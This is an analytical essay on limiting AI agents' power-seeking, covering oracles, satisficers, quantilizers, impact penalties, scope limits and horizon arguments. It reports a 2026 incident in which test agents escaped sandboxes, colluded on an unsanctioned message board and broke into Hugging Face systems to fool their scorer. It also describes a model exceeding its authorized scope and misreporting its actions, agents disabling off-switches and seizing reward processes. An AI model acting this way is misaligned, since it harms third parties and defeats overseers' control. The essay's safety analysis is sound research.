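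This makes the oracle a poor adviser on the land tax. To score a forecast of rents under the tax, the government would occasionally have to introduce the tax without seeing the forecast, then wait for the effects. The oracle could more easily forecast rents under the current policy. It might also write library patches, if an automated test could score the erased ones, but it would have no reason to avoid a security hole that the test didn't cover.

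Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. They warn against splitting one answer between two such oracles. Suppose five-bit messages are safe and a question needs a ten-bit answer. If neither half can be checked alone, the oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and both benefit from being released, even if they can't send each other messages. The counterfactual oracle has a different weakness, because it is safe only if it can't manipulate its automated scorer.

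### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents got around both kinds of barrier, the separation between agents and the protection of the scorer. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had the bounded task of retrieving a particular piece of data from a program. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

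OpenAI had also meant the agents to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to find a general way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

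The second step of BoMAI's argument failed here. The agents could affect the outside world before their episodes ended and expected this to improve their scores, so even a bounded task gave them a reason to use outside access. Many of the tasks were also impossible, or nearly so. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that can't finish a task honestly can have a strong incentive to look for outside help, even if the task has a definite end.

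The incident also illustrates that a barrier that makes outside power useless won't deter an agent that is mistaken about its reward. Many agents already had the data they needed but thought the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and by OpenAI's account, the whole effort did not improve their scores.

Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the group. An agent that maximized only its own episode's reward would normally have no reason to do this. But METR notes that some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have been risking little. The behaviour could also have generalized from training on tasks where agents were supposed to cooperate, which is how OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication began.

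The evidence for the central facts is good, because METR's investigators worked at OpenAI without payment and had access to the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. Their account of motives is less certain. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. Neither report describes a test of the sealed room itself, since OpenAI's sandboxes were software barriers on shared infrastructure and its agents were nothing like BoMAI. The reports are still relevant because a developer today is far more likely to use a sandbox than a sealed room.

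Human oversight didn't make up for the weak barriers. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw activity on an earlier message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

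OpenAI now plans more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the agents' reasoning. Stronger isolation will make some work less convenient. The agents needed to install software, so their sandboxes shared a service for installing it, which the agents then used as a message board. To give the library agent a properly sealed workspace, a developer would have to predict every tool it might need and copy each one onto a separate machine before the session began. If the agent then needed another tool, it would have to stop and wait for the next episode.

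## Limiting how much a task may change

When a sealed room is too restrictive, a designer might leave the agent connected to the world and give it a finite goal, hoping that it will stop once it has done enough. Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a finite goal need not limit what an agent does. He imagined an agent told to make exactly one million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarizes the argument using ten. Once the agent has apparently made the paperclips, it always gains more by becoming surer that they exist than by doing nothing. It could have miscounted or misremembered, so it builds instruments to check, and then factories to build better instruments.

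Finite goals cause the same trouble before the agent finishes its work. Suppose a finance ministry asks an agent for a report on the land tax. The agent's utility is 1 if the report arrives by Friday and 0 otherwise. With its one server, the agent has a 0.990 chance of finishing on time. If it rents twenty more, a breakdown matters less and the chance rises to 0.999. The expected utility equals the chance of success, so an agent that maximizes it rents the servers to gain 0.009, whatever the price, because the utility doesn't include it. The agent has a use for more resources even though the task has a maximum score and a deadline.

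### Agents that settle for less

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the ministry's agent can go ahead with one server. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of an agent that makes paperclips. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the threshold is 9, the agent reaches the threshold once it is 90% sure it has made ten, and it doesn't keep counting them.

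The threshold has to apply to expected utility. If the designers instead told the agent to maximize its chance of getting a utility above 0.95, it would be a maximizer again and would rent the servers.

But a satisficer has no reason to refuse the servers either, since a 0.999 chance of success also meets the threshold. Its choice may depend on which plan it happens to consider first. A more serious problem, which Armstrong's title refers to, is that if the agent can modify itself or write other programs, one acceptable plan is to create a maximizer and let it produce the report. This plan might be easy to find, because it leaves the difficult thinking to the maximizer. The threshold also helps only with easy tasks. If one server gave a 0.90 chance of success, the satisficer would have to find more servers.

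Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" adds randomness to the choice of plan. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization where Taylor worked, announced it as an error-tolerant framework for software agents. The designers start with a distribution of plans they consider reasonably safe, such as the ways the ministry's own analysts would prepare the report. The agent ranks these plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. If an analyst would choose a plan with probability $p$, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most $p/q$. Suppose renting the extra servers has the highest expected utility, but only one analyst in 1,000 would do it. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer rents them at most 1% of the time.

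MIRI's announcement gives the example of a maximizer that has to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that drew on ordinary traders' strategies would be at most ten times as likely as those traders to choose one that causes a crash.

Ten times a small risk can still be too much for an agent that works constantly. If the analysts would cause some disaster once in a million reports, the quantilizer might cause it once in 100,000, and over 100,000 reports the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. The limit also has to apply to whole plans, because an agent that quantilized each of 40 commands separately could make a harmful sequence up to $10^{40}$ times as likely. To get much better work than the analysts do, the designers would have to make $q$ very small, which weakens the guarantee.

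### Charging for change

Satisficers and quantilizers limit how hard an agent optimizes. An impact penalty lets the agent optimize fully but makes it pay for what it changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty.

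Krakovna and colleagues want the penalty to stop an agent from breaking a vase to cross a room one second faster, but to let it break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on irreversible changes would forbid both. A penalty can allow only the omelette if it is larger than the reward for saving a second and smaller than the reward for making an omelette.

In the ministry's case, assume that renting the servers has a measured impact of 2 and that the report itself has none. The agent then compares these totals:

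| Weight of the penalty | One server | Extra servers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.999 − 0.002 = 0.997 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.999 − 0.020 = 0.979 |

The penalty deters the agent from renting the extra servers only if its weight is above 0.0045, where it exactly cancels the gain of 0.009. A weight of 0.01 is therefore enough, but a weight of 0.001 isn't. The servers are still as useful to the agent as before, so it will rent them whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. If they raised the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.999, the agent would rent them at either weight.

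### Two measures of change

The simplest measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that this measure fails because it treats all irreversible changes alike. In one of their tests, an agent has to move a box out of its way, either by pushing it to the side or by wedging it permanently in a corner. The agent can't exactly reverse either move, so both receive the maximum penalty and it takes the shorter route, which wedges the box.

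Their alternative, relative reachability, counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\; R(b, x_i) - R(c, x_i)\right)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are all the possible states, $b$ is the baseline state and $c$ is the current one. $R(b, x_i)$ measures how easily the agent could get from $b$ to $x_i$, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1, and $R(c, x_i)$ does the same from $c$. If ten states are fully reachable from the baseline, and the agent can reach only seven of them after deleting some old tax records, the measured change is 0.3. Wedging the box in the corner rules out more states than pushing it aside, so the agent took the safer route under this measure.

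Relative reachability counts only reductions in what an agent can reach, so it is a poor measure of power. An agent that acquires twenty extra servers might receive almost no penalty, because it loses nothing except the money it spent.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count gains as well. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task, and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

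$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose the two auxiliary goals are to translate an archive and to render a film. If the servers would raise the agent's best return on each by 1, the penalty is 2, as in the table. The full method also divides the penalty by a scaling factor so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. Power can be defined as the average return an agent could achieve across many goals, which is close to what the penalty is based on, so the penalty should detect a sudden gain in power.

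Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back in danger and blocking a moving pallet. With 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, the agent behaved as intended in all five worlds. A comparison agent that used relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests.

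The off-switch result shows why the penalty has to cover gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. An agent that disables the switch stays on and keeps its ability to pursue all of them, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. When the penalty covered gains too, disabling the switch counted as a large change from being shut down, and the agent didn't disable it. In that test the agent could finish its task only by disabling the switch, so it didn't finish, as the designers intended.

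Random goals work here because the abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. Breaking a machine makes almost any goal that involves machines harder to achieve, so the designers can protect the right goal without listing it. Turner and colleagues found that even five auxiliary goals were enough in the crate test, but the worlds were tiny and the successful agent had a perfect model of them. Turner reports in his thesis that the method also scales to more complex environments. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact version of relative reachability, which compares every pair of states, is impractical beyond simple grids.

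### Choices inside the formula

Both measures depend on the baseline, and a poor choice can cause the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

| Baseline | Comparison state | Example of unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the agent began | Takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
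| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Spills coffee in a car it is driving, because doing nothing would have crashed the car anyway |

The ministry's agent could have the vase problem. Under the inaction baseline, it might deliver the report on Friday, collect its reward and then persuade the minister to ignore the report, because that would make the world more like one in which the report was never written. In the grid worlds, the stepwise baseline prevented this because each action was penalised only once. But the stepwise baseline needs a sensible definition of "doing nothing", and for an agent halfway through updating a payment system, stopping could be the most disruptive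 option.

The designers must also choose what to measure. Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, although people care far more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. In attainable utility preservation, the designers choose the auxiliary goals. If none of these goals benefits from computing power, the servers have no measured impact. The formula also covers only what the agent itself could achieve. Suppose the agent starts a separate program that rents the servers, uses them only for the report and takes no other orders. The agent would be no better at translating archives or rendering films, so the penalty could be close to zero.

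The penalty also depends on when it is measured. For example, an agent whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Measured one step ahead, the penalty for disabling the switch rather than doing nothing is only 1, because an agent that does nothing at the first step can still disable the switch at the second. Comparing the agent's future with actual shutdown gives a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used.

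To fix this, they imagine the agent doing nothing for several more steps after each option, and compare the results at the end. Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses effects that appear even later, so they add up the differences at every future step, with less weight on distant ones. Either way, the agent needs a model of what happens after it stops. For the image library, the model would have to predict that someone will find a security hole in the patch next year. Effects have no natural end date, so someone has to set a further bound by choosing how far ahead the model predicts and how much to discount later effects.

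The hardest choice is how to count the effects a task is meant to have. Suppose the ministry's report has a measured impact of 150 because it may lead the minister to reform housing taxes. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty is 1.5, which is more than the whole reward, so the agent writes nothing. The weight must be above 0.0045 to deter the agent from using the servers and below 0.0066 to allow the report. If the report's impact were above 220, no weight would do both. The designers could exclude intended effects from the measure, but they would then have to specify which effects of a tax reform they intend.

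In the grid worlds, a similar problem limited the penalty weight to 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and always received the full penalty. Because success earned a reward of 1, an agent with a penalty weight above 1 did better by never finishing.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty to language-model agents and adjust the weight during use. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and penalize actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. After each action, the weight changes by

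$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the observed harm, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will tolerate and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, one fully harmful action would raise the weight from 0.001 to 0.0105, enough to deter the ministry's agent from renting the servers next time. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of harm stayed close to the chosen target. This is a practical answer to the problem of choosing a weight for frequent, visible mistakes. It is much less useful for a mistake that takes ten years to notice, or one that nobody can afford even once.

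### Excluding causal routes

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) exclude chosen causal routes from the agent's objective, so the agent gets no credit for results it achieves through them. They do not try to measure the size of effects. The decision theory LCDT is similar, but it deletes every causal arrow from an agent's decision to other agents' decisions, whereas with path-specific objectives the designers choose which arrows to delete.

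The method is for what they call "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. A person's political beliefs are an example. The designers estimate how the delicate part would develop if the agent took some default action. The agent then predicts the reward for each option as if the delicate part would develop that way whatever it did:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, \mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}},\, a}$$

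Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward, $a$ is the action being considered, $\pi$ is the policy the agent expects to follow after it, and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar{a}}$ is the delicate part as it would be under the default action $\bar{a}$.

In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent evaluates its plans as if the person will stay on the path. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it can still respond to changes it had no reason to cause.

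For the ministry's agent, the designers could mark the number of servers under its control. The agent would then assume that it will have one server whether or not it rents more. Both plans would have a 0.990 chance of success, so it would have no incentive to rent. The designers don't have to tune a weight, and the method doesn't limit the report's influence. But it covers only the servers under the agent's control. The agent could still improve its chances by persuading another department to run the analysis on that department's machines, unless the designers had anticipated this too.

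The choice of route matters more for advice. If designers mark the person's decision about a job in another city as delicate, an adviser gets no credit for helping them decide well, which is the problem with LCDT. If designers instead mark the person's reliance on the adviser, the adviser has no reason to make the person dependent on it but still has a reason to give a clear answer. The designers would have to observe this reliance, though, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that psychological states are hard to observe.

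Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the recommender simulation from Krueger and colleagues, treating users' preferences as the delicate part. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, and accuracy barely fell. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. No method stopped the drift, because even random recommendations change users' preferences in this simulation.

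The method is safe only if the delicate part is also what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that an agent is unlikely to damage it without trying. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut under random fumbling. Some political beliefs may be stable in this sense, but software security isn't, because a programmer can create a hole by accident. The calculation also needs a causal model of the situation, because experiments alone can't establish these effects for anything longer than one step. An agent in a simulated world can have such a model, but a ministry has no reliable causal model of its housing market.

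### Authorized scope

Agent developers rarely use any of these formulas today. They usually limit an agent to its authorized scope, the actions it has permission to take. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several ways to do this. The Progent system lets developers write policies that give each tool call only the privileges it needs, and the POLAR system blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets providers label their tools "read-only" or "destructive", but the labels are only advisory.

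Scope can be given an exact definition. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines an agent's "collateral damage" as

$$W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

which is the set of changes the agent made, $W$, minus those the user authorized and a few that count as routine bookkeeping. This involves no weight and no prediction of the future, so a program can check it from a record of the agent's actions. It ignores the size of the effects, however. An unrequested comment on an internal ticket counts as collateral damage, while a patch that breaks thousands of programs doesn't if the user authorized the edit.

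The paper tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email", but there are two such messages, so the agent should ask which one the user means. In another, the user wants a reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket.

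Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. The second figure somewhat overstates the problem, because ambiguous requests had no goal that an agent could fail to meet, so those runs always counted as successes. On tasks with a clear request, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The rates varied widely between models with similar success rates. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both completed about 88% of their tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

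People don't always agree on where the boundary lies. Three annotators reviewed a sample of the changes, and when a clear majority of them agreed, their verdict matched the benchmark's in 72 of 78 cases. They agreed that the agent should have asked for clarification in only 10 of 13 requests that the benchmark treats as ambiguous. The benchmark also has no coding tasks. For the image library, a user would have to list the files the agent may edit, and a program would have to check the patch against that list.

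In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, a rule requiring confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but it also lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points. Having agents preview their changes reduced task completion less, but it made a statistically significant difference for only one model.

OpenAI faced the same trade-off in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, and it described what it had done less accurately than its predecessor did. According to Digital Trends'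 *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it also sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

The model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorized behaviour. These press accounts draw heavily on the Journal's report and give no failure rates, so they don't show how often the model exceeded its scope. They are still good evidence that the problem was serious, because OpenAI paused the release despite a strong commercial reason to go ahead.

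Scope limits an agent's actions without changing its aim, so the two can conflict. If the ministry forbids its agent to rent servers, renting them would still raise its chance of success from 0.990 to 0.999. The agent therefore has a reason to look for a reading of its instructions that allows the servers, or for someone who will approve the request without reading it. Training an agent to persist through obstacles may make this worse, since a missing permission is also an obstacle. Designers could instead train the agent to value staying within its scope for its own sake, but they would have to check that it had learned this and not just to avoid getting caught.

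## Whether a short horizon removes the incentive to gain power

A ministry can forbid its agent to rent servers, but the agent may still have a use for them. Designers shorten the objective horizon to try to remove that use, because power that arrives after the last outcome the agent cares about is worthless to it. This works only if power takes longer than the horizon to become useful. That time depends on the agent's abilities as well as the task, so a horizon that is short enough for one model may be too long for another.

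### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli have a very general result about which goals favour power. It applies to any decision procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and selects an outcome. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, and let $p(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the procedure selects something from $A$ when its parameter is $\theta$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ by $n$ permutations if these conditions hold:

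1. Whenever $\theta$ makes $A$ more likely than $B$, each of the $n$ permutations turns $\theta$ into a parameter that makes $B$ more likely than $A$.
2. The procedure can accept all of these new parameters.
3. Different permutations never produce the same new parameter, even from different starting points.

Permuting a reward function means giving the same rewards to different outcomes. A parameter and all its permuted versions form an "orbit", and the theorem is a count within each orbit:

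$$\left|\{\theta' : p(B \mid \theta') > p(A \mid \theta')\}\right| \;\ge\; n\,\left|\{\theta' : p(A \mid \theta') > p(B \mid \theta')\}\right|$$

The proof matches each parameter that favours $A$ with $n$ parameters that favour $B$, and no two parameters that favour $A$ share a match. At least $n$ times as many parameters therefore favour $B$ as favour $A$.

In the simplified Pac-Man game, $A$ contains only death, and $B$ contains the cherry and the apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three endings in six ways. Four of them give the 10 to a fruit and so favour survival, and the other two give it to death. This count is the minimum that the theorem allows for $n = 2$.

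The theorem also covers agents that don't maximize. Turner and Tadepalli prove it for an agent that draws a few outcomes at random and takes the best, a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes above its threshold, and a quantilizer whose starting distribution treats all outcomes alike. Optimizing less hard is therefore not enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion. For other quantilizers they offer only a conjecture, which requires the starting distribution to make every outcome in $B$ at least as likely as any in $A$. A quantilizer based on the habits of analysts who almost never rent extra servers wouldn't meet this condition, so the result isn't an argument against basing quantilizers on cautious human behaviour.

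### More steps lead to more outcomes

The theorem doesn't mention time, but the horizon affects how many outcomes there are to count. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to switch itself off. If it does, it stays off. If it stays on, it chooses between two new states at every later step, and no two paths lead to the same state. After $T$ steps, switching off leads to one end state and staying on leads to one of $2^{T-1}$. If the agent cares only about the end state, all the utilities differ, and we count every permutation of them equally, the chance that "off" is best is

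$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{T-1}}$$

The share of goals that favour switching off over staying on is 1/2 at $T = 1$, 1/9 at $T = 4$ and 1/1025 at $T = 11$. Each step after the first increases the share that favour staying on, so the effect begins at the second step. The tree fits a more general result in Turner's thesis, that a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases.

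The tree exaggerates the effect, because real paths often rejoin and an agent may not care about most of the differences between end states. If the agent cared only whether its tests passed, the 1,024 states at $T = 11$ would form just two groups, and whether "off" belonged to the better group would matter much more than the number of paths.

Turner and Tadepalli analyse a less artificial case, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player searches a temple for keys, swords and other items while avoiding traps. They imagine an agent whose reward depends only on what is on the screen at step 1,000, and consider every way of assigning rewards to the possible screens. Far more screens are possible if the agent has left the first room, since it may have collected different items, scored different totals or ended up in any of the other rooms. For an agent that finds the best screen,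 the theorem holds with

$$n = \left\lfloor \frac{N_{\text{leave}}}{N_{\text{stay}}} \right\rfloor$$

where $N_{\text{leave}}$ is the number of screens that the agent can see at step 1,000 only by having left the room, and $N_{\text{stay}}$ is the number of other screens it could see then. They don't count the screens. If there were, say, 2 million that required leaving and 1,000 that didn't, at least 2,000 times as many permutations would favour leaving as staying.

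The proof assumes that the agent acts for a reasonably long time. If it acted for only the first few steps, it couldn't get through a door, so every screen it could reach would show the first room and no reward function could favour leaving.

The agent's ability matters as much as the number of steps. To be sure of finding the best screen, an agent would have to search every sequence of 1,000 moves. DQN, an early algorithm that combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the reward. Turner and Tadepalli think that changing the reward probably can redirect Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for games like this. If so, Go-Explore would tend to leave the first room and DQN would not, even though both have the same 1,000-step horizon.

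Turner and Tadepalli's analysis also shows why an agent that cares only about its present action is a special case. Suppose that in the opening position of a video game, every move except climbing down a ladder soon kills the player. An agent that cares about step 1,000 will climb down under most reward functions, because dying leaves few screens it could reach by then. But if the agent cares only about which of the five moves it makes now, most reward functions favour one of the four that lead to death. Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind of retargetability less worrying and less useful.

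In the model behind Turner, Smith and colleagues' earlier theorems, an agent with a discount factor of 0 has no incentive to keep its options open. Reward belongs to the state the agent is already in, so every action is equally good. The theorems still hold in this case, as they do for every other discount factor below 1, because they allow ties. As Thorstad sets them out, they show only that keeping options open is best for at least as many permutations as the alternative.

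With a discount factor slightly above 0, the agent moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward. In one of Turner, Smith and colleagues' examples, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down permanently. If all the rewards differ, each option is best for about a third of the permutations of those rewards, even though the rooms lead to more states. The theorems still hold, but the tendency they describe almost disappears. Their conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense applies to discount factors near 1.

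### When gathering resources pays

In the tree, the agent gives up nothing by staying on. But getting money or computing power usually takes time that the agent could spend on its task. A short horizon weakens the incentive to get them because the agent may not be able to make up the lost time.

Suppose an agent earns 1 at each step by working. Alternatively, it can spend the first step gathering resources, which earns 0, and then earn $1 + g$ at every later step. Over $H$ steps, working throughout earns $H$ and gathering resources first earns $(H-1)(1+g)$. Gathering resources is better when

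$$(H-1)(1+g) > H \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g > \frac{1}{H-1}$$

If the agent instead looks ahead forever with a discount factor $\gamma$, working is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and gathering resources first is worth $\gamma(1+g)/(1-\gamma)$. Gathering resources is then better when

$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1+g}$$

| Gain per step, $g$ | Resources pay with a horizon of | Resources pay with a discount factor |
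|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | more than 5 steps | above 0.8 |
| 1 | more than 2 steps | above 0.5 |
| 9 | 2 steps or more | above 0.1 |

A one-step agent never gathers resources in this model, because it has no later step in which to use them. With any longer horizon, whether the agent gathers resources depends on $g$, and the safe horizon shrinks as the agent becomes more capable. A weak agent might gain only 25% from twenty extra servers because it can't divide its work among them, so a five-step horizon would give it no reason to rent them. A more capable agent that could run a copy of itself on each server might work ten times as fast, so it would have reason to rent them even with a two-step horizon.

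If getting the resources takes $k$ steps instead of one, they pay when

$$H > k\left(1 + \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

A horizon of $k$ steps or fewer is therefore safe however large $g$ is. This is the best argument for short horizons, since some kinds of power take a long time to get. But a more capable agent may need fewer steps, perhaps because it finds a way into another machine on the second attempt instead of the fiftieth. If the limit is set in clock time, making the agent faster also lengthens its horizon in steps. In 20 minutes, the agent that patches the image library can run 40 commands if each takes 30 seconds, and 400 if each takes three seconds.

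Monitoring can make up for some of this. Suppose the agent has a probability $c$ of getting caught while gathering resources, in which case it earns nothing. The attempt is worthwhile if

$$(1-c)(H-1)(1+g) > H$$

With $g = 0.25$ and a horizon of 20 steps, a 16% chance of getting caught is enough to deter the agent. With $g = 9$, deterring it takes an 80% chance, even with a horizon of two steps. A developer who relied on short tasks and light monitoring for one model couldn't assume they would work for its successor.

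The calculation also overstates how much a short horizon discourages gaining power, because it counts every step the agent doesn't spend working as lost reward. The library agent gets its reward only when the tests pass at the end. If the patch needs 30 of its 40 commands, the agent can use the other ten to get access to a second machine without losing any reward. It then has a reason to do so if the second machine increases its chance of success at all.

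### Control of the reward

An agent can sometimes gain more by changing how its work is scored than by working faster. Carlsmith thinks an agent that cares only about reward within the episode will plausibly try to seize control of the reward process if this would get it more reward. But he considers such an agent less dangerous than one with long-term goals. If no AI system could seize control in less than six months, for example, an agent with a shorter episode would have no incentive to try or to help other systems try. It would have an incentive to report another system's plans if doing so earned it reward.

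The six months aren't a fixed feature of the task, however. Taking over a data centre might require months of preparation, while changing a file that records test results might take a few commands. To see when the second kind of takeover pays, suppose honest work earns a fraction $q$ of the maximum reward at each step. Taking over the scorer requires $k$ steps with no reward, after which the agent gets the maximum every time. Over $H$ steps, the takeover is better when

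$$H - k > qH \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad H > \frac{k}{1-q}$$

Suppose a session has 40 commands and taking over the scorer takes five. If honest work earns 90% of the maximum, the takeover earns more than honest work only in sessions longer than 50 commands, so the agent has no reason to attempt it in this one. If honest work earns half the maximum, the takeover earns more in any session longer than ten commands. An agent that can't do the task at all gains from the takeover in any session longer than five.

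This fits the Hugging Face incident, in which most of the tasks OpenAI's agents discussed were ones no OpenAI model had solved before. Developers can weaken the incentive by giving agents tasks they can do well, or by rewarding them for honestly reporting that a task is impossible. These precautions are least useful for difficult research, where people most want a capable agent's help and where it will often fail.

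Limiting the task can also reduce the incentive to gain power. Carlsmith contrasts making as many paperclips as possible across all time with making between three and five by 5 p.m. today. An agent with the smaller task can probably get more than 99% of the available utility without doing anything destructive. Whether it pursues the rest depends on how strongly it optimizes. Bostrom's agent, for example, optimizes strongly enough to keep checking its paperclips.

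Developers can accidentally lengthen the horizon when they correct past rewards. Carlsmith warns that if developers edit the reward for an old episode, the model may come to care about the number in the database never changing, which would give it a reason to hold on to power indefinitely. For example, a developer who discovers a security hole in last month's library patch might want to cancel the patch's reward. If this happened regularly, training could teach the agent to protect its record, and an episode that seemed to last 20 minutes would have no clear end.

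One practical advantage of an agent that seeks reward only within the episode is that developers can openly let it alter its own reward in a controlled setting and see whether it does. Carlsmith calls this an "honest test" because it doesn't depend on fooling the agent. Such an agent would have no reason to decline the offer and wait for a better opportunity, as an agent with long-term goals might.

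### Influence over people

When a person supplies the reward, an agent can control the reward by influencing that person. Researchers had disagreed about how the horizon affects the incentive to do this. Krueger and colleagues favoured short horizons, but Farquhar and colleagues gave an example in which even a one-step agent had an incentive to influence someone. Others suggested that a longer horizon could remove some incentives. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by identifying three effects, which can apply in any combination to the same kind of influence.

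A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If teaching someone a difficult idea or changing what they want takes $N$ steps, an agent with a horizon shorter than $N$ can't finish doing so during training. It can still exert any influence that fits within its horizon.

A longer horizon also allows the later rewards from influencing a person to outweigh the initial loss. For example, Bob, the user whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist, objects at first, and his later approval takes three steps to outweigh that objection. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states of mind and can't return to the original one after changing. If changing the person gives the system a higher long-run average reward per step than it could ever get by leaving them alone, then changing them is optimal once the horizon is long enough. (Bob's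 case differs slightly because he returns to his old views if the system stops.) The resource calculation has the same structure, since any $g$ above zero is large enough for some horizon.

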